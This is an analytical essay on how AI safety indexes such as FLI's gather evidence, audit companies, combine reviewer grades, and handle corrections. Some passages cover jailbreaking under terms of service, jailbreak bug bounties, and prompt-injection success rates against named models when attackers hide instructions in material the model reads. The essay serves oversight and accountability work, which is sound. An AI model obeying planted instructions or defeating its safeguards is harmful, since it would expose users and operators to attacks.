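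FLI's main solution was to choose indicators on which public evidence shows differences between the companies. This keeps the comparison grounded in evidence but leaves out some of the most important subjects. For instance, companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so FLI looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks their models create. A company could be very good at testing whether its model can hack other people's computers and still protect its own computers poorly.

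If an indicator measures what a company tells the public, a rating body should count silence as non-disclosure. Silence is only weak evidence of what happens inside a company, but it becomes stronger if the company has refused to answer a direct question. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company denies them access without a good reason, as accounting standards already allow. An index publisher can draw a similar but weaker inference, because the companies never agreed to answer its questions.

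### What inside access adds

An assessor with inside access to a company has to take less on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much an assessment still relies on trust.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks with several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; practice that differs from the paperwork; any concealment |
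| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the model's inner workings, internal records and staff in several teams | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; broken rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to the models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves collusion or tampering with the monitoring |
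| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several teams, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Cheating methods that nobody has thought of yet |

An auditor at AAL-1 still takes most of the company's statements at face value, while an auditor at AAL-2 relies mainly on direct evidence. The AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's internal tests, compares release decisions with the written rules, and confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. The last check is needed because companies can change a system's filters, tools or instructions without changing the underlying model, and a finding about the old setup may not hold for the new one.

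At AAL-4, auditors assume that the company may be trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from arms control treaty verification and think governments might need it to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 by mid-2026 if companies invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They suggested early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, with a lot of uncertainty. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to place inside their companies could get the access that AAL-2 needs, but to produce an audit they would also have to sample the records and sign a conclusion.

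Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit at AAL-1, the lowest level, costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. AAL-1 audits of one system at each of the nine companies in FLI's index would therefore cost about $2.7 million to $5.4 million in total.

That narrow scope is a weakness of low-level audits, because an auditor might correctly conclude that a company's flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier version that the company built for one customer or uses only internally. FLI covers more of each company's conduct in much less depth. An index should use audits as evidence for the indicators they cover and state each audit's assurance level, so that readers don't mistake three weeks of testing for a full inspection.

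### What an access contract can cost

Agreements that grant inside access usually give the company some control over the timing, scope and publication of the work. The survey answers that FLI published describe these terms in unusual detail.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave outside testers at most two to three weeks of continuous access before release. OpenAI and Meta gave testers versions without the usual safety training, while Google DeepMind switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. All three limited how many requests testers could send.

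Publication terms are stricter. OpenAI lets testers publish freely about a model once it is released, but they need its approval to publish results from before then. It also makes the final decision on what its system cards report about the testers' work. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of testers' findings. Anthropic lets evaluators publish after a review in which it may remove material.

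OpenAI cites METR's statement that OpenAI's review of one METR report did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. This is reassuring about that report, but readers have no way of knowing about findings that were never published.

An assessor has the most bargaining power before it has produced any results, so that is when it should ask for a fixed period in which the company can point out errors and trade secrets, after which the assessor may publish. The contract should also let the assessor disclose what the company removed, delayed or refused to show. Without that right, readers may assume that a gap in the report means no problems were found. Quick access to an independent mediator would keep the company from using a dispute over scope to delay the work until time runs out.

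Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors be free to widen the inquiry when they find something unexpected, and that companies not read, keep or train on the test questions without permission, because a model that has already seen the questions will look better than it is. Auditors can plant distinctive text, called canary data, in a test set. If a later model can reproduce that text, its developer has probably trained it on the test. Google DeepMind told FLI that it does not log what testers send. OpenAI offers, on request, not to retain it where technically feasible.

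The assessor should also write down its questions, measurements and pass marks before testing starts, a practice known as pre-registration. The company then cannot plausibly claim that the assessor chose a standard after seeing which one the model would fail.

A rating body that compares companies also risks penalizing those that cooperate, because inside access will reveal more of their problems. The fairest approach is probably to grade every company only on the kinds of evidence the body can get for all of them, and to publish the inside findings next to the grades.

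### Testing without permission

A rating body can avoid these contracts by opening ordinary accounts, as Common Sense Media does to test chatbots, but it must then accept the same terms of service as any other user. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, the leading companies' terms prohibit independent safety research. They bar researchers from jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its restrictions), even to find out whether it could threaten national security.

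These rules exist to stop misuse, but *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Yong and colleagues, 2024) argues that they also discourage honest testers, some of whom fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* says these can be unresponsive.

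The most likely penalty is an account ban. This can seriously harm a rating body, which may need access to repeat a test when the company disputes the result. The company could also sue for breach of contract.

Criminal liability is less likely. The main American computer misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access computers without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to use a system do not break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. This ruling makes it hard to treat asking a chatbot a prohibited question as a crime. Testers take a bigger risk if they get round a ban or reach other users' data.

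In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and it may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias or for its advice to suicidal teenagers, since such problems are not obviously security flaws.

Longpre and colleagues want companies to fill this gap with a safe harbour, a promise to protect people who follow certain rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow established practices for reporting security flaws, and not to close their accounts. Both promises would cover tests that draw out harmful material prohibited by the terms of service. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter supporting a safe harbour in March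 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

Brundage and colleagues would protect testers only if they could show that they had followed disclosed rules, reported problems responsibly and not misused sensitive information. These conditions are meant to stop criminals from gaining protection by calling themselves researchers. This protection works better against lawsuits than against account bans, because a company may suspend an account long before anyone examines the user's motives. To protect testers from bans, companies would need to register them in advance or offer a fast appeal.

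Brundage and colleagues would extend similar protection to auditors, who might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest systems for fear that a company will sue over an unfavourable report. They also warn against a rule that leaves neither the developer nor the auditor liable when a system causes harm.

Companies could adopt a safe harbour without waiting for a law. HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes, has published a standard version for them, according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*. It can help only people who test the systems of companies that adopt it. Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice have already made a similar promise.

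The bug bounties that FLI catalogued in June are much less useful to a rating body. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that defeats its safeguards generally, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one through a biology programme that ended in June. Both companies made participants sign non-disclosure agreements, so a rating body that found a serious flaw this way could not use it to justify a public grade.

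Google lets researchers decide when to disclose a flaw, although it expects advance notice. Meta protects researchers who follow its rules, but only for privacy and security flaws. xAI excludes model behaviour. FLI found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

A rating body that wants to test anyway should first write to the company, describe its methods and ask for permission. If the company refuses or doesn't reply, the rating body would have no protection, but the letter would be useful evidence of good faith. Its testers should use only their own accounts, stop once they have enough evidence to support a finding, and report dangerous findings privately before publishing them.

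### What to keep for each indicator

The evidence file should let an outsider trace each judgement without contacting the person who made it. The table shows a possible entry for one of FLI's indicators, using facts FLI published about OpenAI.

| What to record | Example: outside testing of GPT-5.5 before release |
|---|---|
| The exact question | Could outside experts test the model before release and publish freely? |
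| Model version and cut-off | GPT-5.5, including early versions given to testers; 3 June 2026 |
| Sources, with page numbers, dates and saved copies | OpenAI's system card and survey answers |
| Who vouches for the facts | OpenAI, for how long testers had access and on what terms |
| Evidence in the company's favour | Several outside groups took part, and some received a version without safety training |
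| Evidence against it | Testing ended after staff were already using the model widely; publishing early results required approval |
| What is missing, and why | Findings that some government testers prefer to keep private |
| How far anyone has checked | The terms of access are the company's own account |

Missing evidence needs precise labels. FLI's sheets use "Not Mentioned", "No public mention" and "Not specified", which do not show whether anyone asked the company. Better labels would separate four situations: the researcher searched and found nothing, the company did not reply, the company refused to answer, or the company confirmed that it does not follow the practice. If no benchmark result exists, the entry should be blank, not zero.

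If the rating body ran its own tests, it should also keep the prompts, settings, dates, number of attempts and full outputs, including the attempts that found nothing wrong. Because chatbots' answers vary, a screenshot of one alarming answer shows only that the chatbot can give it. With the complete record, another tester can estimate how often it does.

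## Turning evidence into a grade

Two rating bodies can rank companies differently from much the same evidence. SaferAI scored Meta's safety framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%. FLI's panel used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence, but gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The frameworks changed somewhat between the two exercises, but the scoring rules also differ. Stelling and colleagues mark down vague wording, and they found Google DeepMind's framework full of phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". FLI's reviewers could decide for themselves how much weight to give such wording.

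### FLI's formula

A reviewer reads the evidence on a company in one domain and gives a single letter, deciding privately how much each indicator matters. FLI converts the letter into a number on the American college scale, where A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7 and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It then averages twice:

Domain score: D = (g1 + g2 + … + gn) / n

Overall score: S = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + D5 + D6) / 6

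Here g is one reviewer's grade and n is the number of reviewers who graded that domain. Each grade makes up 1/(6n) of the overall score, so a grade in a domain with three reviewers counts more than twice as much as one in a domain that all seven graded. FLI's description of its method does not give n for any domain.

The six domains count equally, but each contains between four and ten indicators. If a reviewer weighted the indicators in a domain evenly, each of the four on existential safety would make up 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing 1.7%. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so that topic would make up an eighth of a company's grade. Military use of AI, one of nine indicators under current harms, would make up less than 2%. FLI probably did not intend these exact proportions, but it made them the default by sorting the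 indicators into domains this way.

### From a score to a letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) scale assigns a number to each letter grade but has no rule for scores in between. FLI appears to round down. Anthropic got a C+ (2.3) with a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B- (2.7). In the previous edition, Alibaba Cloud got a D- with a score of 0.98, although a D starts at 1.0.

OpenAI scored 2.28, which is a C by this rule. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives it a C in the summary table but a C+ in the text just above the same table in the results chapter. The table also marks OpenAI as downgraded, because it scored 2.31 in the previous edition. The drop of 0.03 is too small to show that OpenAI became less safe. Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and FLI added two indicators.

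Rounding to the nearest letter would change six of the nine grades. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would fail. FLI's finding that one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed therefore depends on an unstated rounding rule. Rounding down is reasonable, since many people would expect a company to reach 2.3 before it gets a C+, but FLI should disclose it.

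The letter grades are also sensitive to individual reviewers. Neighbouring letters are usually 0.3 apart, so if one reviewer raises or lowers a company's grade in one domain by one step, the overall score changes by 0.3/(6n), where n is the number of reviewers who graded that domain. That is 0.017 with three reviewers and 0.007 with all seven. The table shows how many such changes, all in the same direction, would have changed a company's overall letter. The counts could be off by one because FLI rounds its scores to two decimal places.

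| Company | Score | Letter would become | Steps needed, 3 reviewers per domain | 5 reviewers | 7 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | 3 | 5 | 7 |

If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, OpenAI would have received 42 grades, and slightly higher grades on three of them would have kept it at a C+. xAI was closer to passing than it appears in the table, because the step from F to D- is worth 0.7. If two or three reviewers had given it a D- instead of an F in a single domain, that could have moved it out of the failing group.

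### Does the order survive other rules?

Anyone can roughly recalculate the overall scores from the published domain letters. Averaging the letters gives every company a lower score than FLI's, by between 0.06 for Google DeepMind and 0.31 for Z.ai, as one would expect if FLI rounds the domain scores down too. It also puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, while FLI has Z.ai ahead by 0.01. If FLI published the domain scores to two decimal places, readers could reproduce the ranking exactly.

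The next table compares FLI's scores with those from four other ways of combining the same grades. In the fifth column, current harms make up half of the total and each other domain makes up a tenth. In the last column, each company gets the grade of its worst domain.

| Company | FLI's score | Average of letters | Without current harms | Current harms count half | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
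| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 2.61 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.12 | 2.06 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.94 | 1.97 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 0.91 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1.02 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 1.09 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.27 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.42 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.07 | F |

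The top four companies are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and leaving out any single domain doesn't change their order, even on the least favourable scores that their letters allow. The first three each have a better letter than Meta in every domain, so no weighting could put Meta above them. Anthropic leads in all six domains except risk assessment, and OpenAI could come first only if risk assessment made up more than half of the total.

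Lower in the ranking, the order depends on the weights. If the current harms domain is left out, xAI probably moves from seventh to fifth, because it got an F there after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors. If current harms count for half the grade, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overtake Meta. Reviewers thought Alibaba Cloud did better than expected on safety benchmarks, but marked Meta down for its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding. A parent might reasonably prefer those weights to FLI's.

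An average also lets a company offset a weak grade in one domain with a strong grade in another, as Anthropic's B+ for information sharing helps to offset its D+ for existential safety. Common Sense Media avoids this by letting a single severe harm determine a product's rating if it occurs often enough. If FLI graded each company by its worst domain, six companies would fail and Anthropic would lose its lead over OpenAI. Those grades would be a useful warning about existential safety, but they would hide the differences between Meta and Mistral.

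NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* includes a version of Mistral's complaint that the method penalises open models. The complaint has some basis, since one of FLI's indicators measures whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining a model. But that indicator cannot explain Mistral's last place. If the nine indicators under current harms counted equally, raising Mistral's mark on this one from the lowest possible to the highest would add about 0.08 to its score and leave it behind DeepSeek. Other indicators may also favour closed models, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud release open models too and scored more than twice as high as Mistral.

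### Expert judgement or fixed rules

SaferAI leaves much less to the individual reviewer's judgment. Its scorers rate each of 65 criteria at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, using a written description of each level. A criterion gets 0% if the framework does not mention it and 50% if the framework covers it moderately, with important gaps. SaferAI then uses fixed weights to combine the scores into four equally weighted dimensions.

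The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a score sheet that follows SaferAI's criteria. Risk identification makes up 25% of the total score, and the classification of known risks makes up 40% of that. Half of the classification score depends on whether the framework covers the risks described in the research literature, so this criterion is worth 5% of the total.

Outsiders can use these weights to check SaferAI's arithmetic. Anthropic's four dimension scores are 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, which average 34%. Outsiders can also check the judgements, because Stelling and colleagues publish a score, the quotations behind it, their reasoning and suggested improvements for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. FLI's reviewers could write brief justifications for their grades, but nobody can trace a B- back to the indicators.

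SaferAI's ranking is easier to reproduce than FLI's, but its order is easier to change. Anthropic beat OpenAI by 34% to 33%. Without the risk governance dimension, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is even easier to reverse. If Google DeepMind moved up one level, from 50% to 75%, on a criterion worth 5% of the total, it would gain 1.25 points and pass Meta. The rules make it clear why a company got its score, but Stelling and colleagues chose the weights according to their own view of what matters.

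The Foundation Model Transparency Index removes most of the remaining judgement from scoring by giving a company either one point or none on each of its 100 indicators. In the first edition, Stanford CRFM explained that yes-or-no scoring simplified scorers' work, reduced subjectivity and made it easier to keep indicators from overlapping. The drawback is that a nearly complete disclosure can score zero, the same as no disclosure.

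This design also makes it easy to measure whether scorers agree. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that two people independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time, up from about 85% in the two earlier editions. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. The companies averaged about 31 points at that stage, and two scorers awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed 57% of the time. The actual scorers closed about three-quarters of the gap between 57% and perfect agreement, which is good. This shows that they understood the rules in the same way, but not that the rules measure the right things.

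SaferAI has no comparable figure. One researcher scored three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. The reviewers could see the first scores, which probably made them more likely to agree. Stelling and colleagues concede that the boundary between levels such as 25% and 50% is not always sharp. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposed seven criteria, 21 indicators and six grades, also acknowledges that neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart.

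Fixed rules also show companies what to write. SaferAI's criteria reward a framework for containing a commitment, whether or not the commitment is any good. A company could get credit for defining a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything, or for promising an outside audit by an unqualified auditor. It could also ignore its promises. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but xAI then released Grok 4 without a model card. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. G42's framework may be good, but SaferAI's help probably helped its score.

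The transparency index has a different loophole. A developer that lacks some information, such as the energy use of a cloud provider's computers, can earn the point by saying so and naming the provider. If a contract forbids disclosure, explaining the restriction is usually enough. This is fair to companies that cannot get the data, but it also means companies lose fewer points for agreeing to secrecy clauses.

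FLI's panel is harder to game because companies do not know how the reviewers weigh the indicators. Experts can also recognise empty promises. One reviewer dismissed the safety pledges that some companies had signed as "generic and used only as a reference", but the pledges still raised some grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published safety frameworks, yet each got a D- in that category, one step below xAI, which had published one. Reviewers also gave the two companies credit for having dedicated safety teams. Under SaferAI's system, there would be nothing to score without a published framework.

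Fixed rules and expert judgment suit different questions. FLI could use rules to score factual indicators, such as whether a company signed the EU's Code of Practice or filed a report under the G7's voluntary scheme. Its reviewers could then spend their time on questions that need judgment, like the quality of a company's plan for controlling very advanced AI. FLI could also publish default weights for each domain and ask reviewers to explain any departures.

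### What to publish with the grade

FLI's grading sheets define the grades in absolute terms, and its report summarises the reviewers' comments. FLI's description of its method doesn't explain why individual grades are confidential. Secrecy protects reviewers who may later need a company's help, and it makes them less likely to soften a grade that the company would otherwise read.

As a result, nobody outside FLI can tell how far the reviewers agreed. A domain score of 2.7 could come from three reviewers who all gave a B-, or from one A-, one B- and one C-. Readers would trust the first result more, and in the second case they would want to know what the reviewers disagreed about.

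Without the numbers, readers have to rely on FLI's account of what the panel thought, which can make one person's opinion look like a consensus. FLI's summary lists safety efforts by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and reports that panellists judged them "entirely inadequate". In the detailed findings, that phrase comes from one reviewer describing Anthropic's plan. FLI also reports that "reviewers" thought companies' retreat from their promises to pause has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The detailed findings attribute this view to one person, also writing about Anthropic. Other panellists may have agreed, and a count would show whether they did.

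FLI could disclose much more without revealing how any reviewer graded. It could state how many reviewers graded each domain and release the grades without names, shuffled for each company so that nobody could trace one reviewer's grades across companies. In domains with only two or three graders, even this would be risky, because a reviewer could use their own grade to work out the others'. For those domains, FLI could report only whether the grades were within one step of each other.

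It should also give a range for each overall score. Suppose five reviewers graded each domain, and their grades typically differed from the domain average by 0.5, which is between one and two steps. If those differences were unrelated across domains, the margin of error on the overall score would be about 0.18 either way. OpenAI's score would then lie between 2.10 and 2.46, which could be a C or a C+, so a customer who required a C+ would be relying on a distinction the method cannot support. Anthropic's range, from 2.48 to 2.84, would be just above OpenAI's.

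These figures are only illustrative because the actual spread is confidential. If some reviewers are strict in every domain, the true margin would be wider. But strict reviewers mark all companies down, so they affect the letter grades more than the ranking. As a simpler check that needs no assumptions, FLI could recalculate the index seven times, leaving out a different reviewer each time, and publish each company's highest and lowest scores, along with any change in its letter grade or rank.

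Changes to the method need the same openness. For Summer 2026, FLI added indicators on military use and serious safety incidents to its current harms domain. Meta's grade in that domain then fell from D+ to D-, and readers cannot tell how much of the fall came from Meta's conduct and how much from the new indicators. Reviewers give one grade for the whole domain, so to separate the two, FLI would have had to ask them to grade it both with and without the new indicators.

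An index can make this comparison with little effort, but only if enough of its rules stay the same. When the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index dropped in 2025, only nine of its 100 indicators were unchanged, while 36 were adapted from old ones and 55 were new. Nine indicators are too few to measure a trend. The researchers also rated a different set of companies and had to gather the evidence themselves for the six of thirteen that sent no report. A better way to update an index is to replace a limited share of the indicators at a time, number each version, and score at least one edition under both the old and new rules.

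## Giving the rated company a hearing, publishing and correcting

A rating body can catch mistakes by showing each company its evidence before publishing. For example, OpenAI would probably have noticed that one of the survey answers under its name was about Google's Gemini, and Google DeepMind would surely have questioned a score of zero on a bias test. But the company will also want a better grade, and may use the review to stall or to pressure the reviewers.

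### How Stanford's researchers handle objections

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives unusually detailed figures on its hearings. For the first edition, in 2023, Stanford CRFM sent each of ten companies its score on all 100 indicators, with the source and reason for every score. The companies had two business weeks to object and could cite only information that was public by 15 September, the evidence cut-off. Eight of them contested a total of 70 scores, for a net gain of ten points. Many objections came from misunderstandings about what an indicator meant, so Stanford CRFM tightened its definitions.

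In the 2024 edition, companies could also earn points by disclosing information for the first time. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) describes several weeks of emails and video meetings, after which the companies checked their reports and approved their release. In 2025 the first reply was due within a week, though many discussions went on longer. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies clarified or corrected their entries on an average of 18.9 indicators. The hearing raised their scores by an average of 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average of 40.69. AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

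The gains were probably so much larger than in 2023 because companies could now add new information. This suits an index of openness, since a company that discloses something during the hearing has done what the index measures. A safety index needs a stricter rule. If a company produces a document showing that it tested a model in May, an index with a June cut-off should count it, but a promise to start testing should wait for the next edition.

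Stanford's hearings have two weaknesses. The researchers promised companies in 2023 to keep their correspondence private, so outsiders cannot see which arguments worked, and the team that set the scores also judged the objections. One member of that team took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the index came out. According to the paper, the scores were final by then and a colleague independently reviewed this member's work, but an outside referee would have been more reassuring.

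### What FLI offers

The Future of Life Institute asked the companies questions but did not show them its findings. It gave the evidence sheets to its reviewers on 3 June, the day it stopped collecting evidence. Its published method has no step at which a company sees its sheet or draft grade, no space for a reply and no appeal. The index's web page lists an email address for "feedback and corrections" and suggestions for how each company could raise its score. Publishing that advice is better than giving it privately, but companies get it only once the grade is out.

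A hearing matters most when the evidence includes a serious allegation. FLI's report repeats press claims linking Anthropic's technology to a missile strike on a school in Iran. Its introduction also includes the response of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who told Bloomberg he did not know how the military had used the system. But Bloomberg published that interview on 10 June, a week after the reviewers received their evidence. If FLI had sent Anthropic the allegation in May, the reviewers could have read it alongside the company's answer.

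FLI could give companies a hearing without delaying publication much. Since 35 of its 37 indicators came from the previous edition, it could send each company its old entries with the survey and ask what had changed. It could then send the new sheets to the companies and the reviewers on the same day, and ask the reviewers not to submit grades until they had received the corrections.

### From draft to withdrawal

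| Step | What it protects against | How it goes wrong | Rule that limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice: the company gets its evidence sheet, with sources | Plain mistakes and allegations the company has had no chance to answer | The company leaks the draft or threatens to sue | Send the evidence before any grade exists |
| Window of ten working days to correct facts | Errors that only insiders would spot | The company stalls, or shows one flattering page of a long document | Same deadline for everyone; count only evidence that the rating body can publish |
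| Log of changes | Private favours | Entries record the change but not the reason | List the request, the evidence and both versions; apply each ruling to all companies |
| Company's reply, printed beside the grade | A one-sided account | The reply turns into an advertisement | Set a word limit and add a short note on any false claim |
| Appeal to people who did not grade | Reviewers defending their own mistakes | The company appeals everything, or lobbies the panel | Hear only errors of fact and breaches of the published method; the grade stands meanwhile |
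| Dated correction | Quiet edits | People who repeated the error never hear of it | Keep the old version online and write to those who cited it |
| Expiry or withdrawal | Old or unsound grades that still look valid | The company escapes a bad grade by releasing a minor update | Keep the old grade visible, with a label, until a new one replaces it |

Stanford allowed companies ten working days to respond in 2023, far longer than the two days' notice that the EU's ESG Ratings Regulation requires. Ten days should be enough for a company to check a few dozen facts about itself. If a company needs longer, the rating body should extend the deadline for all companies or for none.

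Leaving the grade out of the notice to the company prevents most bargaining. Stanford can safely show companies their scores because each score depends on whether a particular disclosure exists. FLI's reviewers weigh the indicators privately, so a company shown its letter grade could only argue that it deserves a better one. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that audited companies be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions.

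Companies may also approach the reviewers directly, since FLI publishes their names and some of them work in the same small research field as the companies' staff. All messages about a grade should go through FLI's staff, and reviewers should report any approach so that staff can add it to the log.

The log should also protect companies that don't complain. If Meta persuades the rating body that a certain kind of document satisfies an indicator, DeepSeek should get the same credit for the same kind of document. Stanford's researchers made a few such changes in 2025 to keep their scoring consistent across companies.

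Withdrawal is for grades that were wrong when published. If a company's survey answer turned out to be false, for example, FLI should withdraw the grades that relied on it and explain why.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral appeared in FLI's index for the first time in July and came last, with an F in every domain except information sharing, where it got a D-. It had not answered the survey, although Max Tegmark told AFP that FLI had "reached out many, many times". Mistral told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, NDTV reported. In a statement to Axios, Mistral said that because it releases the weights of its models, the businesses that use them decide how to adapt them and can add their own safety controls. It also argued that open models are a check on a handful of companies deciding for everyone else what is safe.

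None of this disputes a fact. FLI found that Mistral had not published a safety framework or explained its governance, that its leaders played down the risks of advanced AI, and that its models did badly on safety benchmarks. Mistral could challenge any of these findings with a document or a test result. If it had published a framework by 3 June, FLI should correct the sheet and ask the reviewers to grade that domain again, because Mistral's failure to answer the survey does not excuse a false statement about it.

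Mistral's complaint is about the criteria. It should get a reasoned public answer but not a new grade, because changing the criteria for one company after the results are out would be unfair to the other eight. FLI could start by separating the indicators that depend on openness from those that don't. The indicator on whether users can strip out safeguards clearly depends on it, but is worth too little to lift Mistral off the bottom. A company with open models can publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy as easily as one with closed models.

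The benchmarks are a harder case because testing a bare model can understate the safety of the finished product if the customer adds good controls. But many customers won't, and they need to know what they are starting with. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of the AI safety start-up Gray Swan, made this point when the company launched a tracker of model risks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, open models were generally easier to manipulate. Attackers who hid instructions in material a model was reading succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Neither figure is for Mistral, but they show why an index should test open models as released.

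Mistral has a better point about concentration of power. FLI lists such concentration among the harms its index does not capture well, so it should concede that Mistral gets no credit for reducing it. FLI could also ask how far the argument applies to Mistral's whole business, since Mistral did not release the weights of Mistral Medium 3, the model on which Stanford's researchers scored the company in 2025.

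FLI should publish this answer next to Mistral's statement and invite comments on the indicators before it starts the next edition. A company that objects at that stage cannot know how it will score, so its arguments will be easier to accept as sincere.

### Companies that stay silent

A rating body that leaves out companies that don't cooperate gives companies a reason to refuse. In 2025 Stanford's researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven sent reports. The researchers scored six more without their help because they were too important to omit, and the other ten received no score. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all mainly sell to businesses, although one company that declined to take part argued that this sort of transparency did not suit such firms.

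A company that does not send a rater its own report may lose few points if it publishes enough elsewhere. Stanford CRFM notes that Anthropic and Mistral both sent reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the researchers compiled the 2025 reports themselves. Anthropic's score fell by 5 points and Mistral's by 37. The indicators and models had also changed, but for both companies.

FLI is right to grade companies that ignore it. It should still send them their evidence sheets, as Stanford's researchers did with the six that had sent no report, because a company that won't fill in a survey may still correct an error. The published grade should state when FLI contacted the company and that it did not reply. In its press release for the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), FLI praised the participation of five companies as "a win for transparency".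 The number did not rise this time, so praise alone may not persuade the other companies to take part.

A company that stays silent during the response window should keep the right to report factual errors at any time. It should not be able to appeal using evidence it chose to withhold during that window. Otherwise, the best strategy would be to stay silent and appeal later.

### Corrections and a grade overtaken by events

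Besides the mismatch between OpenAI's two overall grades, FLI's report contains another error: it refers to "the eight companies" and then names nine, though the web page has the right number. With a dated list of corrections, readers would know which version to trust and whether any grade had changed.

Errors also spread through the press. The AFP story that NDTV carried put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. FLI's table has them the other way round, and the story itself places DeepSeek behind xAI, which was seventh. FLI should ask outlets to fix such mistakes, because more people will read the story than the table.

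Some grades are accurate when published but later go out of date. The evidence on OpenAI's outside testing concerned GPT-5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two days after FLI published its grades (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). OpenAI had first limited the new model to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that there was time to assess its abilities. This limited release might have improved OpenAI's grade for risk assessment, or the new model's abilities might have made the same testing look inadequate.

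Only part of OpenAI's grade depends on which model is its flagship. The risk assessment domain and the benchmarks under current harms cover a company's current flagship, but releasing a new model did not change OpenAI's whistleblowing policy. FLI could therefore leave the other grades alone and add a note to the affected ones, such as "Risk assessment: C+, for GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026, and the panel has not assessed it."

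The overall grade also needs a note because it is so close to a boundary. If the panel had raised OpenAI's risk assessment grade from a C+ to a B- for the new model, the company's overall score would have risen from 2.28 to about 2.35, which is a C+. A customer relying on the C in August could not know whether it still applied.

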